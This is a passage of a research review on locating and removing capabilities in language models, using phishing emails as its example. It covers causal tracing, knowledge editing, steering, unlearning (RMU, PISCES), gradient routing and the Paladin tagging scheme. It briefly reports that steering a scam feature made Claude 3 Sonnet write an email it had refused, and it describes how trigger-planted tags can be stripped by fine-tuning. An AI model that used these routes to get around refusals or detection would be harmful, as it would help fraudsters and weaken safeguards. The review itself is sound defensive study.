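Restoring p fully restores the output, so its indirect effect is 1, equal to the total effect. Ablating p alone changes nothing, because q is still there, even though the tracing result makes p look like the location of the behaviour. The behaviour disappears only when both signals are removed. Tracing would also give q an indirect effect of 1, and the two effects would add up to twice the total, which suggests that the signals duplicate each other.

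Restoration tests whether a signal is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the output were the smaller of p and q, the results would be reversed. Restoring either signal alone would have no effect, while ablating either would reduce the output to 0.

The example can also illustrate overriding if it includes a third signal, r, which is normally 0, and the output is the largest of the three. Neither tracing nor ablation would show that r has any effect, since it is 0 in every run. Yet setting r to 5 changes the output to 5. The edit works even though r held no information about the original behaviour. It leaves p and q intact, so the old output returns if anything later resets r.

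In phishing, a model might have two routes for making a password request sound official. A researcher who restored one route could correctly report that it was enough to produce a phishing email. A developer who then disabled that route might find that the model still wrote the same email using the other.

### More ways for an intervention to mislead

In the two-signal system, q was active all along. In real models, some components can also contribute more when others are removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified attention heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the end. When they knocked out all of these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because backup heads that had contributed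 much less before took over the copying. A list of the components active in normal use can therefore omit the ones that would replace them.

An intervention can also succeed through a pathway that the model does not normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a model's activations. The direction may combine one part that varies with the information but doesn't influence the output and another that can influence the output but hardly varies on ordinary text. Patching the direction uses the first part to activate the second, so the output changes as if the researchers had found where the model stores the information. They also found a link between such patches and rank-one edits like ROME's, which may explain why edits work in layers that causal tracing does not identify.

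A third problem is that more than one circuit may explain the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate circuit, and several different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour. A large language model has far too many candidates to check. A researcher who finds a circuit that accounts for a model's phishing emails has not ruled out another that does so equally well, and deleting the first might leave the second working.

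### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) accepted much of this criticism in *Mechanistic Unlearning* but drew a different lesson from it. In their experiments too, choosing components by causal tracing often worked no better than updating the whole model. They attributed this to the kind of component that tracing finds. Tracing selects components with a large effect on the answer, and they argued that this favours components that turn knowledge into an answer over those the knowledge comes from.

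Earlier research had divided the recall of a fact into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLPs look up the sport and add it to the activations at the name. Later components extract the sport and output it as the answer. If an edit disrupts only the extraction, the model still retrieves the sport, and a different question may still elicit it. Guo and colleagues therefore expected edits at the lookup stage to last longer.

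They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who played basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport at each layer and picked the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to make the model name a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned components selected by tracing, an equal number of parameters chosen at random, or the whole model.

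The location made a clear difference on three tests:

- When the researchers asked about the sport in multiple-choice form, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.
- When they retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, up to 63% of the lost accuracy on the other half came back after edits guided by tracing. After edits at the lookup stage, only about 20% came back.
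- After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the true sport in early layers with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. After edits at the lookup stage, they read it much less well.

The probe result is the weakest independent evidence of the three because Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the layers. The multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem.

The advantage did not appear in every task. For example, when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most locations did about equally well. The retraining test separated the locations only for the small groups of athletes. In the other tasks, the models either relearned the facts easily whatever the location or did not relearn them at all. CounterFact's answers don't fall into three classes, so the team had to find the lookup stage by patching paths between components. The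 resulting edits again held up better on multiple-choice questions. Both searches involved manual analysis and depended on earlier research into how models recall facts.

### A test where the location is known

In these experiments, nobody knew for certain where the model stored a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing the location themselves. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on texts about invented people, including their email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Texts about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of the model's weights.

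The researchers then tried to make the models forget half of the groups. They measured precision as an AUROC (0.5 for guessing) for how well signs of editing separated the right weights from the rest. They compared existing methods with an "oracle", a simple method given the exact weights to change.

In the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses, while the oracle, which was given the answer, scored 0.915. SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle, even though it barely favoured the weights that stored them, so a test of the model's answers alone would hardly have distinguished the two methods.

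The difference appeared when the researchers tried to recover the addresses. They fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details, then asked up to 200 times for each of 100 supposedly forgotten addresses. The oracle's model leaked the fewest. SimNPO's model leaked more, and the models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which first choose where to edit, leaked many. But SimNPO's model resisted recovery of phone numbers and driver's licences as well as the oracle's did, so imprecise edits are not always easy to undo.

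*LACUNA* supports Guo and colleagues' view that editing the right part of a model can make forgetting last. It also supports Hase and colleagues, because existing methods for finding that part did badly, and an output can change without any edit to the weights responsible for it. The test is artificial because the researchers forced each group's details into a fixed set of weights, whereas ordinary training may spread a fact more widely. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that precise localisation may be unrealistic in that case, and suggest confining sensitive information to known weights during training.

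### From a fact to a skill

Researchers concentrate on facts partly because facts suit their tools. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that a fact has a subject, a relation and an object, which give an editor a clear unit to change and a clear target. Researchers don't yet know whether the same patterns hold for other kinds of learning.

Even a single fact can take two edits to change with ROME, because each edit works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's most famous landmark. General rules are more scattered across layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in three models and found that a rule's formula and its description in words had their largest effects in earlier layers, while worked instances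 had theirs in the middle layers. Editing only some of these layers could leave a model that states the new rule but still applies the old one.

Skills may also move during the training meant to change them. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through fine-tuning. The parts of a circuit in attention, which the researchers associate with skills, shifted much more than the parts in MLPs, which they associate with factual knowledge.

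They then fine-tuned Mistral on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer general science questions. One version updated only the 800 components they had identified as the arithmetic circuit, and another updated 800 random components. Both did better than fine-tuning everything, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. The improvement seems to have come from changing fewer parameters, regardless of which ones. A circuit extracted after ordinary fine-tuning was a better guide to which components to update, but a developer does not have that circuit before fine-tuning.

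Chen and colleagues also compared removing biological knowledge from a model with removing its ability to continue a repeated pattern. Updating the identified circuit instead of random components raised the forgetting score from 0.716 to 0.736 for the knowledge, but only from 0.952 to 0.955 for the pattern. This fits their claim that localisation helps more with facts than with skills, but the support is weak because both gains are small and the pattern task left little room for improvement.

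Phishing resembles the second kind of task more than the first. It has no subject token where the model looks up a fact, and the output is hundreds of tokens long with no single right answer. It is also unclear which part of the input a researcher should corrupt. Adding noise to the word "phishing" in a request might show where the model represents what the user wants, but not which parts of the model make the email sound like it came from a colleague. Guo and colleagues' approach would need an account of the stages in writing a deceptive email, which nobody has produced, and the model would also use some of those stages to write honest emails.

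Editing facts may still help against phishing, because a phishing agent uses some knowledge that a developer might be able to edit, such as how a particular mail system checks senders. But a model that can search the web could look that information up again.

The work on facts suggests how to test whether a phishing skill has been located. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one input in deciding where to intervene. A developer could disable the proposed components in one copy of the model and an equally large random set in another, then compare how well each copy writes scams and honest emails. The scam requests should include pretexts and formats that were not used to find the components. The developer should then retrain both copies on a few phishing emails and measure how quickly the skill returns, since a model that has lost only its usual way of producing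 scams may need very little training to develop another.

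## Removing a capability from a model

A developer can remove a capability from a model by changing its activations every time it runs, or by changing its weights once. Researchers then have to check how much this damages the model's other capabilities.

### Steering and what it costs

Raising the scam-email feature made Claude 3 Sonnet write an email it had previously refused to write. Lowering such a feature might help prevent scams, but it could also affect other behavior. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how steering affects the rest of a model. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations and gave the steered model standard tests.

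Steering any of the tested features by a multiple between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable.

Even small multiples had unexpected effects. Raising the multiple from −5 to 5 for a feature active on discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did (21.6% against 3.9%). However, a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories tested without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

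Anthropic had chosen the features by the text that activated them, and concluded that this text does not reliably predict what the features make a model do. A feature labelled "phishing" might therefore help the model write scams, explain them or refuse to write them.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares steering a model with asking for the behaviour in a prompt. The researchers steered with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several features. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and calculates how much to change each one. The researchers tested 14 behaviours on two Llama models answering 171 MMLU questions. Another model rated each answer for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

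| Method | Llama 8B: behaviour | Llama 8B: coherence | Llama 8B: correct answers | Llama 70B: behaviour | Llama 70B: coherence | Llama 70B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Steering | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

Steering changed the behaviour more than a prompt did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the larger model's by 13. Prompting for the same behaviours caused no such loss, so the steering itself seems to be responsible. The loss varied a lot by behaviour: steering the smaller model to be educational cut its accuracy to 25%, while steering it to be persuasive left accuracy at 61%.

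These experiments mostly added a style. Suppressing a skill may have fewer side effects, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing on text where the feature was already inactive, whereas adding a constant alters every token. But nobody has shown that switching off the scam-email feature would stop the model from writing scams. Steering also works only while the software running the model applies it.

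### Unlearning after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that the model loses a chosen skill or piece of knowledge. A widely used method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. They also published WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that includes questions about cyber attacks.

RMU fine-tunes a model to corrupt its activations on text about the unwanted subject. Like most unlearning methods, it is also designed to preserve performance on other text. The developer needs examples of both kinds of text but doesn't need to know where the model stores the knowledge.

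Further training can restore removed knowledge, so researchers also measure how much comes back. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried RMU on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned trees or forests. When they had labelled every such story, RMU made the model worse at predicting them than any other method they tested. Most of this effect disappeared after they trained the model again on 64 of those stories.

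A test like WMDP for phishing could be useful for showing whether a model had lost its knowledge of how an attack works, but a model could fail every question about mail servers and still write an email that a finance department would believe.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

PISCES is a more targeted method that Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to edit the MLP weights themselves. An MLP's output is a weighted sum:

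output = a(1)v(1) + a(2)v(2) + … + a(m)v(m)

Here a(i) is how active neuron i is on the current token, and v(i) is a list of numbers, stored in the weights, that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Because v(i) has the same form as an MLP output, an SAE trained on those outputs can also break v(i) into features.

To erase a concept such as Harry Potter, PISCES works as follows:

1. It calculates which words each SAE feature makes more or less likely. It keeps the features whose strongest words mostly concern Harry Potter, and a person checks the selection.
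2. It passes every v(i) through the SAE to find how strongly each chosen feature is present. M is a feature's highest strength in any v(i) at that layer.
3. Wherever a feature's strength is at least τM, it changes the strength to −μM. The developer chooses τ, which sets how many neurons the edit affects, and μ, which sets how strong it is.
4. It rebuilds the edited lists and puts them back into the model.

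As an invented example, suppose M is 4, τ is 0.5 and μ is 1. PISCES then sets the feature's strength to −4 in every neuron where it was 2 or more. Those neurons now push the model away from words about Harry Potter.

PISCES selects features by their direct effect on the model's output instead of relying on causal tracing, which predicts poorly where an edit will work. However, this makes the selection less reliable in early layers.

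Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including guns, golf and uranium, from two models. They asked 50 open-ended questions about each concept, along with questions about similar subjects. They then trained the edited models on text that covered the concept but did not contain the answers, to see how much knowledge returned. The table compares PISCES with RMU and gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's.

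| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) | Erased concept after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

On Llama, the two methods worked about equally well before the further training, but the RMU model then regained nearly everything it had lost. The PISCES model recovered less, though it still returned to about two thirds of its original score. Barez and colleagues describe the accuracy after PISCES as near chance, which is a little generous because a model could hardly ever guess the answers to open-ended questions. Barez is an author of both works. Their survey illustrates the method with an imagined bomb-making example, and neither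 work tests the method on a skill.

PISCES worked best on concepts that closely matched the SAE's features, such as golf and baseball, and worst on concepts that didn't, such as uranium. The model also tended to lose more general knowledge when removing a concept involved more features, probably because each rebuilt list contains small errors.

Both findings suggest that phishing would be hard to erase. The method would select features that promote words such as "phishing" and "scam", but a good phishing email doesn't contain those words. It mentions invoices, passwords and deadlines. Erasing the obvious features might leave a model that can't explain what phishing is but can still write the email. Erasing the features for invoices and deadlines as well would make the model worse at writing ordinary office correspondence.

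### Choosing the location before training

Unlearning and concept erasure both start with a finished model, in which the unwanted knowledge may be anywhere. With gradient routing, the developer chooses which part of the model will store the knowledge before the model learns it. The developer can then delete that part without having to search for it.

For each piece of training text, a training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight so that the model predicts the text better. Leaving out some refinements, the rule with gradient routing is

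new weight = old weight − η × m × gradient,

where η is the size of the step. The mask m depends on both the text and the weight. If m is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual. If m is 0, it doesn't change. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the outputs of chosen layers as the gradient passed backwards through them, which affects the weights less directly than this formula suggests.

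The developer doesn't have to label all the relevant text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this effect absorption. Once part of a model has learned something useful for related text, the model uses the same part to process that text, so it is less likely to learn the same thing again elsewhere.

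In the experiment with children's stories, researchers added extra neurons to a model with 28 million parameters, routed the stories about trees and forests to those neurons during training, and then deleted the neurons. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more knowledge than filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of the training data. When all of them were labelled, filtering was more robust. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories.

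The side effects were larger in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to a small part of its first eight layers. Deleting that part initially harmed the model's predictions more on ordinary educational text than on text about dangerous biology. A little more training repaired most of the general damage. Even after the model had also trained on two examples of the biology text, its loss (a measure of prediction error) was 0.182 higher on that text than before the deletion, and only 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

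Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme and its partners. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge and apply the mask directly to the weights:

| Training text | While the model reads it | Weights that learn from it |
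|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole model runs | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as wanted | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Whole model runs | All weights |

The text labelled as wanted teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero permanently.

### Text with the wrong label

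Filtering works well when the labels are right, but the model still learns fully from any unwanted text the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues measured how much masking reduces this problem. They trained models with up to 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To compare what the models had learned, they also trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish.

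In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The "leakage" was therefore about 0.7%, compared with 100%, by definition, for filtering. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models.

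Suppose a training set contains 10 million tokens of phishing guides and the classifier misses 2 million. After filtering, the model still learns from all 2 million. With masking and 1% leakage, it would learn about as much as it would from 20,000 tokens. This assumes that phishing behaves like Spanish, which is doubtful because Spanish is much easier to tell from English than a fake invoice is from a real one.

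Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology, a less clearly defined subject, from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter dropped only articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology, while a strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology.

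Among models that were equally good at other subjects, masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter did. It also kept more medicine, chemistry and environmental knowledge than the strict filter did. However, an ordinary model could have reached the same level of general knowledge with about 5% less compute.

The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps of further training to predict biology as well as a model that had learned it normally. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and a model treated with RMU needed only 50. In this test, masking was therefore about as hard to undo as filtering, and both were much harder to undo than RMU.

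These models are tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, because models this small are too weak for tests of dangerous skills to be very informative. Leakage fell as the models got larger, which is encouraging, but the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

### Knowing the danger in advance

Masking saves the developer from having to find where a capability is stored in the model, but the developer has to name the dangerous subject before training begins and label a good sample of text about it. If a worrying skill that the developer didn't name turns up in the finished model, there are no reserved weights to delete, and the developer would have to train a new model from the start.

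Reserving weights for a capability suits a subject such as virology better than a newly emerging skill. Someone planning a model in 2020 might have reserved weights for phishing guides, but probably not for the skills an agent needs to research an official, register a domain and write the phishing email. Most text that teaches those skills has nothing to do with crime.

Absorption could also work against the developer. If the reserved weights learn to write urgent requests for money, the model may come to rely on them for honest charity appeals too, and deleting them would make it worse at writing those appeals. Or the other weights may learn from advertising how to persuade, so that the model can still write scams after the deletion. Nobody has tested which of these would happen.

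Cloud and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead keep the reserved part and monitor its activity to detect when the model uses the capability. The developer would already know where in the model to look. This would be less drastic than deletion, but the activity still wouldn't show whether the user was a penetration tester or a criminal.

### What defenders would lose

Cloud and colleagues point out that removing one skill may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. In their example, understanding how a biological weapon works takes much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. The Wikipedia experiment shows a mild form of this, since dropping only the biology articles left the model worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment.

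Phishing has the same problem, because people need to know what a scam looks like to stop one. Security advice often quotes fraudulent emails and explains why they work. If a developer filters out that text, or routes it to certain weights and later deletes them, the model may become worse at telling a worried employee whether a message is genuine and at checking suspicious mail automatically.

None of these researchers tried to remove phishing, so the size of the loss is unknown. A developer could measure it by testing the model before and after removal on writing scams, recognising scams and writing honest persuasive emails. Removal would be worthwhile only if the score for writing scams fell much further than the other two.

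It seems unlikely that a model could lose the ability to write phishing emails without its legitimate writing suffering, because deleting its skill at persuasion would also spoil its fundraising letters. It is more realistic to remove knowledge that is useful mainly to attackers, such as ways to get a message past a particular mail filter. Even then, the model could get the missing knowledge from elsewhere. Barez and colleagues note that a model with access to online search may find it there, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to users who supply the knowledge in the prompt. For example, a fraudster could paste in an old phishing email and ask for a version addressed to someone else.

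A developer who uses masking can get two versions of a model from a single training run. The version with the reserved weights could go to verified security teams and the other to the public. By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Someone who got past the safeguards on a masked public model would reach a model with less of the dangerous capability.

### Models that anyone can download

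Removing a capability matters most for open-weight models, which people can download and run outside the developer's control. Barez and colleagues point out that users can remove any filter shipped with the model, and that recalling a model after its release may be impossible. The developer's changes to the weights are the only safeguard included in every copy, and users can change the weights too.

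Filtering the training data produced the strongest result in the survey for such models. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted attempts to teach them the subject after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens. But fewer than half of the texts the team's classifier flagged were hazardous, according to Shilov and colleagues, and filtering removed more than 8% of the training data. An equally cautious phishing filter would probably remove a lot of marketing, customer service messages and security advice.

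Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Paladin*, accept that people will use open models to write phishing emails, so they train the models to mark the text. Before releasing a model, the developer fine-tunes it to include a hidden tag in its answer in response to a trigger, such as a request for a "phishing email". Anyone who knows the tag, such as an email provider, can then look for it in incoming mail.

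The simplest tag is an invisible character after a word such as "Dear". Pang and colleagues also tried a subtler tag made up of small changes in word choice. To find it, a detector has to compare how likely the text is under the altered and original models.

The method was tested on LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5, with three ways of training the models to tag phishing emails with an invisible character. When requests contained the words "phishing email", models trained on tagged examples put the character in nearly all the phishing emails and almost none of the harmless ones. Searching the emails for the character took less than a second, while ChatSpamDetector, which uses a language model to read each email, took five to seven minutes for the same number of messages.

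But a criminal has no reason to use those words. The next table shows how many phishing emails the invisible tag caught when the requests did not contain those words. The ranges cover four settings for how much the fine-tuning could change the model.

| Method | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on tagged examples | 0.4–14.3% | 0.8–4.7% | 1.1–8.2% |
| Training to prefer tagged answers | 44.2–92.1% | 82.3–98.8% | 35.3–42.7% |
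| Rewarding tagged answers | 29.2–42.5% | 37.1–54.7% | 29.9–36.4% |
| ChatSpamDetector (no tag) | 81.3% | 81.7% | 43.6% |

These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract of over 90% accuracy in every scenario. The best figures, for LLaMA 3, are also misleading. In the main test, the same kind of training led the detector to flag more than 80% of harmless emails from that model, so a high catch rate is weak evidence that the detector can tell phishing from harmless email.

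Checking for the subtler tag detected about 80% of phishing emails, but took several hundred times as long as looking for the invisible character. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 250 untagged phishing emails, as a criminal might, detection of the invisible character fell by more than 30%, while detection of the subtler tag was largely unaffected. This was a fairly weak attack, and they acknowledge that people who know about the tags can easily remove them.

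Paladin therefore depends on secrecy, which is hard to keep if many email providers have to know what to look for. It might still catch careless criminals who download a popular model and use it unmodified. A trainer's practice emails would also carry the tag, but this is easier to handle than a refusal, because the employer can set its own mail system to let them through. Paladin would not affect criminals who keep using models released without tags.
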